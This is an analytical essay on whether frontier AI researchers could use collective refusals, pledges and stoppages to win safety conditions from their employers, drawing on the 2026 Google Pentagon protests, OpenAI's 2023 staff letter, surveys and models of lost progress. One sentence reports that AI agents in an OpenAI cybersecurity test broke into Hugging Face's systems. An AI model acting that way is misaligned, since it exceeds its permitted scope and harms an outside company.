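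The drive's supporters have won one concession, which they got by resigning. The day after Google announced its Pentagon contract in April, Sofia Liguori began what Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, calls a personal sick-out, using a mixture of sick leave and holiday, but it changed nothing at Google. In October she and another researcher resigned over military work, and their colleagues began checking their own contracts for the lifelong ban on criticism that Liguori had made public. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that by 5 November Google had said it would drop such restrictions for new staff, but not from existing contracts. By December it was looking at existing contracts as well.

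Google began to make concessions on the gag clause in about two weeks, after making none on the Pentagon contract in more than six months. The clause was embarrassing, other frontier companies had nothing as strict, and Google gave up almost nothing by removing it.

DeepMind staff have threatened "research strikes", but no public report describes one taking place. A strike designed to be undetectable might leave no trace, however. Liguori argues that the companies can't withstand strikes because models like Gemini need constant maintenance. This is probably too optimistic about models already in use, which a skeleton staff could keep running for some time. A strike would instead harm development of the next model, over weeks or months. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices across Europe and North America, so Google could move some of the work elsewhere if only London took part.

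### Have the conditions of 2018 gone?

Several current and former Google employees told Fortune that staff have lost the power they had in 2018. They cite layoffs across the industry, the closed forums and managers' hope that AI will replace engineers. A smaller share of staff signed the 2026 letter than the Maven letter, which seems to support their view. About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter, equal to nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people Google's parent company then employed. The 2026 letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, equal to roughly 0.5% of a workforce of about 190,000. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had never heard of the deal because Google hadn't announced it internally.

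For DeepMind's researchers, the claim seems wrong in one important respect, because their employer is still afraid of losing them. The company has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and its personnel managers worry about people leaving. The layoffs weakened the position of ordinary software engineers, who made up much of the Maven protest, much more than that of the people who train Gemini. Turner also gathered 250 signatures in a couple of days without any mailing lists.

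The bigger change is in how much Google would lose by conceding. In 2018 it could give up one small contract and look principled. In 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so refusing would have handed business to Google's rivals. The Pentagon might also have punished Google as it did Anthropic, which it labelled a "supply chain risk" and cut off from military work. A DeepMind researcher described the staff's power to Beatrice Nolan as a matter of "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough", which is harder now that Google has much more to gain from continuing.

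OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that pressure can still win partial concessions from a company. Its Pentagon deal led to staff protests, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Customers may have influenced that decision more than staff did, but nobody can separate their effects.

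The failures of 2026 are also weaker evidence than they seem for anyone designing a union of this kind. Almost everyone who protested at Google that spring signed something and kept working, and those who left mostly did so after the decision. In 2018, people resigned before the outcome was decided, and nine engineers declined a task that Google wanted done. Letters are clearly much less effective than they were, but the people who train a frontier model have not yet tried a joint refusal.

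### Why the OpenAI threat worked in two days

Staff of a frontier company have threatened to leave together once, at OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday he had accepted a job at Microsoft, and about 500 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow him unless the whole board resigned and Altman came back. By the end of the day more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept one of the old directors despite the letter's demand that they all resign.

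Four things helped them, and a safety demand would share only some of these.

The letter said that Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee, and a Microsoft executive publicly offered to match their pay. Signers could therefore carry out the threat without losing their income, their colleagues or their boss. Business Insider later reported that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft, but the board couldn't safely assume that the signers were bluffing. Researchers with a safety demand could also find jobs at other companies, though probably one at a time. They would have to check whether the new employer met their condition, because if it didn't, they would only be moving the dangerous work to another company. A rival that already met the condition could do nearly what Microsoft did by offering to hire the whole group, and it would have a commercial reason to do so.

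The letter contained several requests, but people understood it as a single demand for Altman's return, and anyone could check whether he was back. This is the easiest feature of the letter to copy. Researchers could make a demand that is about as clear, such as that the company publish the results of a named test before it releases a model. If they asked it to "take safety seriously", management could immediately claim to have done so.

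**Aligned financial interests.** OpenAI staff were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. They therefore had a financial reason as well as a moral one to demand his return, and most of the company's managers and investors wanted him back too. A safety demand that delays a product, by contrast, lowers the value of the signers' own shares and sets them against their managers. This difference is the hardest to get around. The best a designer can do is choose conditions that cost the company so little that the signers' shares barely lose value.

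**Public signatures.** Employees could watch the number of names rise through the day, and each hundred made it safer to sign and more awkward not to. Some later said they had felt pressure to join. But public signing works against a group that starts small, because management can see who the first twenty are. After the dismissals of 2024, few people at Google would want to be among them. Organizers of a safety pledge could keep the names secret until enough people had signed, then publish them all together.

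The board's weakness also mattered. The four directors had not fully explained their actions in public, and they faced losing nearly everyone who could run the company. Three of them held no shares in it, and the fourth, Sutskever, had changed sides by Monday. A chief executive who faces a safety demand will be in a stronger position, with investors' support, recruiters looking for replacements and probably most of the staff still working.

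The episode is also an awkward precedent because the staff used their power to remove most of a board that OpenAI's founders had empowered to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Signing the staff letter was not a vote against safety, since the board had not dismissed Altman over a particular dangerous model. But the staff used their power to get what they wanted at the time, which was the return of Altman and their share sale.

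A safety group is unlikely to get signatures from nine in ten of a company's employees, as the OpenAI letter did. But a smaller group might be enough if, as Turner believes, talent in AI is top-heavy. A company might find losing thirty people who know how to run its largest training projects nearly as bad as losing several hundred others. Management would look first at who was on the list and how long it would take to replace them.

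## Estimating how much bargaining power researchers have

An employer will usually meet a condition if it would lose more by refusing than by agreeing. To estimate the loss from refusing, a designer has to work out who else could do the withheld work, how much progress the company would lose without it, and what that progress is worth. These estimates are rough, and they are changing quickly because AI systems do a growing part of the research.

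### How scarce the researchers are

Nobody publishes a count of the people who can do frontier capability research. Belfield cites estimates from around 2018 of the whole field's talent pool, which range from 22,400 to 300,000 people. Very few of them could have taken over a large training run at short notice. Someone inside a company can more easily find out how many people could do so today, by going through one project and asking who could do each person's job next week and who would need three months to learn it.

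Outsiders can use pay as a rough check on researchers' bargaining power. In 2018 AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and the best-known earned millions. By 2026, according to Lovely, leading researchers could get pay packages of a billion dollars. A company wouldn't normally pay people more than it expects to lose without them. But part of the money is for keeping them away from rivals, so the company loses less than a researcher's pay suggests if she declines one task and stays. Employers who offer one person hundreds of times what they offer another evidently believe that a few people hold much of the key knowledge.

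### Belfield's account, and what has changed

Belfield's 2020 paper treats bargaining power as each side's ability to hurt the other by refusing a deal and to bear its own losses. It applies five factors from labour economics, four of which favoured AI staff at the time.

| Factor | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Favourable: services need constant maintenance, and consumers care about reputation | Weaker, as governments and businesses matter more as customers |
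| Bargaining structure | Unfavourable: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements | Still unfavourable, with more retaliation |
| Production | Favourable: skilled staff are hard to replace | Weakening as AI does more of the work |
| Labour market | Favourable: demand exceeds supply | Worse for ordinary engineers, still strong for top researchers |
| Commitment to acting together | Fairly favourable: a small community with a shared culture | Uncertain, in a much larger community |

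Even then, there was little evidence on how committed researchers were. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield warned that newcomers who hadn't spent years at the same small conferences might feel less loyalty to one another.

The paper also describes staff as "veto players", meaning that a government and a company's management would need their agreement before AI researchers took up weapons work. Google's 2026 Pentagon contract suggests that staff no longer have a veto if they object and then keep working.

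Companies have also learned from the early protests. Abdalla finds in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that victories such as the cancellation of Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, have become rarer. One reason is that companies now sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from staff. Staff who want to stop such a contract have to refuse the work before the company signs. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, still regards AI researchers as powerful but agrees that they have resisted less recently.

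A strike by technology staff at the New York Times casts doubt on Belfield's point about maintenance. The strike was well organised and timed for Election Day, but it failed to disrupt operations, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). A cost estimate should therefore start with delay to the next model rather than interrupted service.

### A simple model of lost progress

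Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to H^a, where H is the amount of human research labour and a, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much this labour matters. Losing half the researchers would halve the speed if a were 1 and make no difference if a were 0. The true value is probably in between, because research also needs computing power, and when some researchers stop, the others can use their share of the chips.

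If 20% of the staff stop work for six months, H falls to 0.8 of its normal level. With a = 0.4, progress slows to 0.8^0.4 = 0.915 of its normal speed, a drop of 8.5%, and the company loses about two weeks of progress over the six months. With a = 0.2, progress is 4.4% slower and the company loses about eight days.

These values of a are illustrative, since nobody has published a good measurement for a frontier company. The table gives the loss for other turnouts.

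| Share of researchers who stop for six months | Days lost if a = 0.4 | Days lost if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 16 | 8 |
| 50% | 44 | 24 |
| 90% | 110 | 67 |

A two-week stoppage can be expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) quotes. The company could keep selling its existing models during a stoppage, so it would lose growth rather than current sales. If annualised revenue kept growing by $9 billion a month, reaching each level two weeks late would cost about $4.5 billion over a year. That assumes better models cause all the growth, which surely overstates their effect. If they cause a quarter of it, the loss is still over $1 billion.

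This two-week loss also limits what the group can ask for. An outside test that delayed a release by three days would set the company back less than the stoppage, so management has a reason to accept it. A six-month halt would be about twelve times as long as the loss from the stoppage, so management would do better to wait out the stoppage. If managers see only a one-in-four chance that the signatories will follow through, the expected loss shrinks from two weeks to about four days. A fifth of the staff could therefore plausibly win conditions that delay a company by days, but not by months.

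### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable. If the 20% who stop include the few who know how to rescue a failing training run, the project might halt completely, but if they are all recent hires, it may barely slow down. Timing also matters, since a stoppage just before a major run would do more damage than one spread over a quiet half-year.

Managers can also reduce the loss by moving people from product teams. If this fills half of the gap, the loss at a = 0.4 drops from sixteen days to about a week. The replacements would be slower at first, so they would help late in a six-month stoppage and hardly at all in a short one.

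Lost trust is harder to measure in days. A company that lets a fifth of its researchers walk out because it won't keep a safety promise may struggle to recruit for years, especially among people who chose it for its promises. The refusers could suffer too, because managers might keep them off sensitive projects afterwards. Publicity would also hurt the company with customers and legislators, who would understand that the people building the system had stopped work over a disputed test, even if they didn't understand the test.

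The biggest omission from a formula based on lost research time is probably the concession management makes to prevent a stoppage. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 before the staff had carried out their threat to resign, so the formula would have counted almost no loss. But management may resist even an easy condition because it expects a harder one to follow. A group can reduce that fear by stating all its conditions at the start and promising not to add any for a fixed period.

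### Why the value of human labour may be falling

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that the company's AI model, Claude, led 26% of its research in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

How this affects a depends on whether AI replaces human work or relies on it. Suppose first that AI labour simply adds to human labour. If AI supplies 26% of the total, a 20% fall in human labour cuts total labour by only about 15%. With a starting value of a = 0.4, a six-month stoppage would then cost about eleven days instead of sixteen. Once AI supplies half the labour, the loss falls to about a week, close to the result for a = 0.2, so the effective value of a has halved.

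Alternatively, AI may speed up some tasks while people remain necessary for others. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and AI can do only the coding, total output can at most double, however fast the AI codes. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, discusses this kind of strict bottleneck in a note on Anthropic's researchers. The Decoder reported that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In that situation, a fifth of the reviewers could hold up the output of many AI agents, and they would have more bargaining power than before.

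Researchers' bargaining power may not last if AI takes over more of their work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of the speedup is shaky, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

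Faster research also means that each lost day contains more progress, which helps the researchers for a while. If a halves while the pace doubles, a stoppage by a fifth of the staff sets research back eight days instead of sixteen, but those eight days contain as much progress as sixteen did before.

### Can AI replace researchers' judgement?

Good researchers at frontier companies know which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. This "research taste" has always been scarcer than the ability to write code, and until recently it looked like a safe source of bargaining power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of it by giving 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Participants described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill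 hardly mattered. Everyone had the same budget of 40 hours on one advanced chip.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each task, meaning that it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, including salary, so a manager facing a stoppage could afford many model runs for what the absent researchers cost.

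Some other results are less alarming for researchers. The models' final scores, ignoring how quickly they reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, a setup closer to real research, the two models they tested lost at least half their efficiency, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from random variation.

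None of the 540 model submissions in the test had a structural component that was new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either, so the result gives little reason to think people remain essential. A short contest with a clear score may not call for invention. The test also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, where human researchers may keep an advantage for longer.

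*IdeaTaste* (2026) bears more directly on that choice. It compared over 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work that human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The agents could find the general directions but fell well short on the concrete approaches, and producing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. But the benchmark rewards agreement with human researchers, so an agent would get no credit for a better idea than theirs.

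These results suggest that bargaining power is moving from the many people who run experiments to the fewer who choose research directions, judge ambiguous results and approve AI agents' work. A refusal by several hundred experimenters might have worked in 2024 but might fail in 2027. Forty people in the remaining roles could still hurt their employer by refusing, as long as those roles exist.

### How quickly rivals would catch up

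A delay hurts a company more when a competitor is close behind. Several frontier companies are close enough that a two-week delay could decide which has the best AI model that month. This gives their researchers more leverage than the bargaining model implies. Close competition also limits how much a stoppage at one company can improve safety, because its rivals would keep working.

Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run tend to trail the frontier companies by some months. If the gap is three months, a stoppage that delays the leader by two weeks would use up about a sixth of it. Some followers would slow down too, since they learn from the leaders' models and publications, but they wouldn't stop. So even if researchers at every frontier company successfully refused to do something, others could do it after a limited delay. Whether a careful company should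 give up any of its lead is a separate question, which matters most to people deciding whether to stay or resign.

These estimates change if researchers at several companies refuse work at the same time. Each company loses research time, but none falls behind the others, so a stoppage puts less competitive pressure on management. Agreeing also puts a company at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals face the same condition. For a demand such as an outside test before release, the second effect is probably larger. Managers who privately want the test but fear being the only ones to run it would lose their best reason to refuse.

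### Whether to act now or wait

Lovely argues that researchers should act soon because they are working to make themselves replaceable. Once AI can do all of AI research, companies can buy chips instead of hiring the most expensive workers in the world. He expects this to happen later than 2026, the year the most excited forecasters predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to imply, on a naive extrapolation, that AI systems will be able to fully drive their own improvement in less than a year.

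The case for waiting is that most researchers will not stop work over a danger they can't yet see, and a stoppage with few participants would show management how weak the group was and perhaps who was in it. Incidents may make more researchers willing to stop. In 2026 a group of AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Korean summary of Anthropic's figures, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), 1,386 frontier company employees have already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international efforts to find ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Like other open letters, it is at best a list of people worth approaching.

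Suppose that in the model 20% of researchers would join today and a is 0.4. If a halves while the group waits, the group needs 36% of researchers to impose the same delay. If a halves again, it needs 59%. Waiting makes sense only if support grows at least that fast. According to Anthropic's figures, AI's share of research rose by about a quarter in six months. At that rate, it would reach half early in 2027, and the first halving of a would take about a year. An incident could easily double the number of people willing to act, but nobody can choose when one happens, and it might come after researchers have lost most of their power.

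Another reason not to wait comes from the Jacobin interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise technology companies. They think workers learn where they have leverage only by confronting management over concrete grievances. A small refusal to work over one skipped test would show whether managers can do without the people involved, and would be much less risky than a general stoppage.

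Researchers could also sign a conditional refusal now, while their employer still needs them, and leave any stoppage for later. But a promise to stop work in 2028 would put little pressure on an employer that no longer needed the work by then. Early demands should therefore be for measures that will keep working after researchers lose their bargaining power. Anthropic, for instance, says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk staff. Researchers could use their leverage in 2027 to press other companies for the same access, and the evaluators' work would not depend on the researchers keeping that leverage.

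## Who would join, and who would keep the promise

A fifth of a company's researchers could set it back about two weeks by stopping work for six months, but only if they all do it. Some people who sign will change their minds when it is time to stop, and others will decide that the promise doesn't cover their case. An organiser with ninety signatures needs to know how many of those people would stop work.

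### What researchers said they would refuse

The most detailed survey is from autumn 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least some questions. Each respondent was asked about two of three military uses of AI: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and logistics software. The first question about each use was whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on it.

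Respondents who were opposed then answered a second question about which of several actions they would take if their organization decided to research the technology. For autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid working on the project, 42% would resign or threaten to resign, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Of all respondents, 31% would resign or threaten to, and by the same calculation about 55% would avoid the work.

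The 31% is a poor guide to how many people would quit a frontier company. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and a single survey answer covered both. About 80% of respondents worked in academia, where few employers were likely to start building weapons. Autonomous weapons are also an extreme example, and would probably upset most researchers more than a skipped safety test. While 58% of respondents strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools and 6% on logistics software.

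The following spring, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sent a survey to about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities, and 160 replied (4%). In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) report that fewer than a quarter of respondents felt negative about working on AI projects for the Pentagon, and 7% felt extremely negative.

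Each respondent then read about one imaginary Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Of the 19 who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 42% were willing to work on the project, compared with 86% of the 21 who read about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief. The groups were so small that a single answer moves either figure by about five points. When Aiken and colleagues asked what people would do about the bid, the three least popular answers were resigning or threatening to resign, public protest, and speaking out publicly. People who disliked a contract mostly said they would avoid the project or raise it with a superior.

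Both surveys suggest that far more people will decline a task than leave a job over it. The CSET survey also points to possible problems for an organiser. Only 17% of respondents always knew who was funding their projects, so members may not notice when their company signs a contract that should trigger a refusal. More than three-quarters trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest. People who had already worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them, either because willing people had chosen that work or because they had got used to it. Either way, signatories are easier to find before a project starts.

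A year later the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers. According to Executive Gov (2022), at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, though more than three-quarters of every group surveyed saw Russia and China as serious threats.

All of this predates the current frontier companies in anything like their present form, and concerns military work rather than safety conditions. No comparable survey seems to exist for frontier company staff in 2025 or 2026. The outline for the walkout pledge proposes to start with one, which would ask researchers under what circumstances they would stop work. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, because someone could lose their job if their answer leaked.

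Recent evidence that researchers are concerned is much stronger than the evidence that they would act. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%, yet most respondents presumably kept working. More than a thousand company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing carried little risk for those at Anthropic or OpenAI. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too, and according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both companies endorsed it.

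### Why worried researchers keep working

Outside donors could in theory replace the unvested equity that signatories lose, but the sums are too large. If fifty people each gave up $2 million in shares, a fund would need $100 million to repay them. Managers would also learn less about how strongly signatories feel if somebody else paid for their losses. It would be better to ask signatories to refuse the work without resigning, or to time the refusal just after a date when many people's shares vest. Refusing without resigning won't protect their shares if the company dismisses them. Rival companies often compensate new recruits for the shares they forfeit, but then the researcher is doing the same work somewhere else.

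Management can also use money to split the group. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner imagines Google offering $15 million retention bonuses to the most senior members of a coalition. If a few accept, the rest no longer know who is still committed, and each concludes that quitting alone would achieve nothing.

A researcher on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has about 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker suggests that around two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States got their education elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

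Non-profit research organisations are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B visas, so they could offer these people jobs. The exemption mainly helps people still on student work permits, since someone who already holds an H-1B through a company can usually change employers without being counted against the cap again. Finding the jobs is harder, because the law requires real work. A non-profit can't put fifty researchers on its payroll as a favour, and it would have to find the money for all their salaries within two months. A legal fund could pay for the applications but couldn't extend the deadline. A group's safest course is probably to let members on visas promise less than the others, for instance only to decline a named task.

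**Career damage.** There are perhaps seven frontier companies, and several might not hire a researcher known for walking out, though a rival that already meets the group's conditions could. Keeping names secret helps only until the refusal starts, when managers can see who has stopped working. The damage may also be too subtle to prove, as when a manager puts someone on a less interesting project the following year. Disapproval from colleagues seems to be a smaller worry, at least judging by the CSET survey, in which few people counted it as a drawback of working for the Pentagon.

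Other barriers are beliefs, which money won't change. Someone who maintains the software that feeds data to a training run can reasonably feel that she isn't building anything dangerous herself. In the CSET survey, 91% of respondents thought companies should be responsible for limiting the harm from new AI technologies, while the people respondents most often excused were managers and individual researchers. An agreement can address this by covering everyone who works on a named model, however harmless their own part. That works less well for safety researchers, who are often the most worried people at their company, because many of them believe a model would be more dangerous without their work. If the agreement exempts that work, they can join, but they wouldn't be withholding anything management would miss.

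A related belief is that a replacement would care less about safety. This is often true when one person resigns, but it is much less convincing when forty people with rare skills refuse together, because the company doesn't have forty replacements. A promise that takes effect only above a minimum number of signatures therefore addresses most of this worry. The work could still pass to a less careful company, or to AI agents that don't object to anything, and an agreement at one company can't do much about either.

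Some researchers want faster progress. Some of them expect AI to cure diseases and believe each month of delay means more deaths. A legal fund won't persuade them, and an organiser shouldn't spend long trying. Some might still accept an undemanding condition, such as a three-day outside test, if they think a serious accident would delay progress for much longer. The organiser should leave anyone who objects to even a three-day delay out of the estimate.

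### The Elsevier boycott after four years

The best study of whether people keep a promise like this comes from academic publishing. In 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticised the publisher Elsevier for high prices and for restricting access to research, and a petition called The Cost of Knowledge followed. Signatories could promise not to publish in Elsevier's journals, not to review papers for them and not to do editorial work. Nearly 16,000 people signed, and over 80% of them promised not to publish.

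Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, studied the people in chemistry and psychology who had made the publishing promise, about 500 in each field. They searched databases and personal websites for everything these people had published since signing.

| Outcome after up to four years | Share of signatories |
|---|---|
| Published at least once with Elsevier | 23% |
| Published only elsewhere | 37% |
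| Published nothing that the researchers could find | 19% |
| Could not be identified | 21% |

Among signatories who published at all, 38% had broken their promise not to publish with Elsevier. Among all signatories, 29% of those in chemistry and 17% of those in psychology published with Elsevier.

Heyman and colleagues think 38% is too harsh an estimate of how many people broke their word. Many of these people were among several authors and may not have chosen the journal, and others may not have realised that Elsevier owned it. If only sole, first and last authors count, the rate falls to very roughly one in six. Other errors make the rate too low, because papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected could not be counted, and people got the benefit of the doubt when dates were missing.

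Keeping the promise to boycott Elsevier often required little sacrifice. In *Why I still won't review for or publish with Elsevier*, Yarkoni says he kept it for four years with a couple of exceptions. Some people had warned that it could harm his career, but he only had to think a bit longer about where to send a paper on two or three occasions. An AI researcher who stops work on a frontier model risks much more, so on this basis alone the Elsevier figures are probably an optimistic guide to how many AI researchers would keep their promise.

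In other respects an AI agreement should be easier to keep. The boycott had no end date, so signatories faced the same temptation with every new paper, and nobody was watching. Each could also reason that one more article would make no difference if the others kept their promise. Researchers would avoid much of this if they sat near each other and refused to work for only a few weeks, starting on a fixed day.

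The boycott did win an early concession from Elsevier, which withdrew its support for an American bill to limit open access. Heyman and colleagues doubted that individual signatories would win much more. They thought universities might do better, and pointed to the Netherlands, where universities jointly threatened a boycott that asked journal editors to resign and soon reached an agreement with Elsevier on open access.

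### The autonomous weapons pledge in 2026

In 2018 more than 5,000 people signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. They called on governments to regulate such weapons and promised in the meantime to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, its co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed individually. Their employer had just promised not to build weapons, so signing fitted its public position.

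In 2026 Turner tried to hold signatories to the pledge. He reasoned that he didn't need to persuade Dean to leave if Google signed the Pentagon contract, because by signing the pledge Dean had more or less promised to. The two had lunch in March, and Turner suggested that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Hassabis told Turner to send his proposal to two senior policy staff, who passed him on to more junior colleagues and never gave him a verdict.

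Turner also approached people outside Google. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. At a conference in February, he agreed on stage to poll the members of his association on a public statement supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but the poll never took place. By Turner's account, the association's interim director gave several reasons, including that there wasn't enough time and that Anthropic had already said it would hold firm. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI scientist, declined through his office to make a statement.

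Turner left Google on 9 June. By then he knew of one other person who had quit over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that someone who signed the pledge and works for Google has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold to it, or leave.

This account is Turner's alone, and he warns in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that readers can't check his descriptions of several private conversations. Because the contract lacks binding limits, he guesses that Dean never threatened to leave. After Google dropped its weapons promise in 2025, Hassabis said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which he said had always meant weighing benefits against harms. Turner replies that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that dropped the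 promise. Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, also blames Hassabis for denying the change, but partly defends Dean, who he says has done more than almost anyone else.

It isn't obvious that any of the signatories broke the pledge. Its wording made it easy for 5,000 people to sign in 2018, but also let them do nothing in 2026. It didn't mention resigning, or say what to do if an employer changed its policy. Google had agreed to supply a general-purpose model, and the pledge didn't say whether that counts as supporting autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the answer is clear, and he has a reasonable case. But nobody had the job of deciding, so each signatory could decide privately that they were free to stay.

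### How much to discount a list of names

The discount depends mostly on what people have promised to do. The figures below are guesses and apply to signatories who still work at the company when the trigger occurs.

| Promise | Share likely to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decline one named task | Half to two-thirds | Similar to the Elsevier boycott, with more risk but a clearer moment to act |
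| Stop capability research for some weeks | A quarter to a third | Managers may dismiss people, and visas and shares are at stake |
| Resign | A tenth or less | Few people choose this even in surveys, and fewer do it |
| Uphold a principle | Almost none | The 2018 pledge produced no known resignation among its senior signatories at Google |

The guess for resignation would be far too low for a group that already had an offer from another employer, as OpenAI's staff had from Microsoft in 2023.

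Signatures also go out of date. People change jobs, get promoted or have children, and someone who signed two years ago may now manage the project in question. Asking signers to renew each year would shorten the list and make it more accurate.

Suppose 20% of a company's researchers promise to stop work for six months, but only a third of them do. On the earlier model, with a = 0.4, the company loses five days of progress instead of the sixteen it would lose if they all stopped. At that rate, a group that needs forty people to stop should wait until it has 120 signatures. Managers will make a similar calculation, and they may know better than the organisers which signatories have financial reasons to keep working, such as buying a house.

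Organisers can improve on these guesses by first asking members to do something small and slightly uncomfortable, such as asking their own manager to run a test that was skipped. If thirty out of ninety do it, organisers can plan for thirty members rather than ninety.

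## Conditions to set for companies

By the earlier estimates, if a fifth of a company's researchers stopped work for six months, they could set it back by about sixteen days, or about five if only a third of them kept their promise. These delays limit what the group can ask for, so it should look for demands that would set a company back by a few days at most.

Plenty of cheap demands are useless, though. A condition is probably worth refusing work over if it passes six tests:

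1. People with different views of AI risk can accept it. Someone who fears human extinction and someone who mostly fears hacking should both be able to sign without adopting the other's reasons.
2. A responsible company can meet it cheaply.
3. Staff can see a breach. If only four people on a safety team would know, the other signatories have to wait for one of them to leak it.
4. The breach comes before the harm. A skipped test is a better trigger than the accident it might have prevented, because management can still go back and run the test.
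5. The wording is hard to evade, even for a manager with a good lawyer and a launch on Friday.
6. The law doesn't already secure it. There is little point in risking a job for something a regulator will enforce anyway.

Few conditions pass all six, partly because the tests conflict. Vague wording makes a text easier to sign and also easier to evade.

### How wording affected three open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as Right to Warn. According to The Hill, they asked companies not to use agreements that ban criticism over "risk-related concern" and to support "a culture of open criticism". These requests would have required almost nothing of the companies, but six of the 13 signed anonymously. The organisers may not have wanted a long list. But the letter also accused the signers' employers of using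 confidentiality agreements to silence them, which is uncomfortable to sign by name while you still work there.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Over 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The best-known signers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, worked outside the frontier companies.

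This demand sets a high bar, and an employee could hardly act on it. She couldn't tell which training run would produce a superintelligence, and no existing body could declare a scientific consensus. Agreeing would require her company to abandon its main goal, so it would lose far less by waiting out a stoppage. People can reasonably ask governments for such a ban, but it doesn't work as a condition for employees to set at one company.

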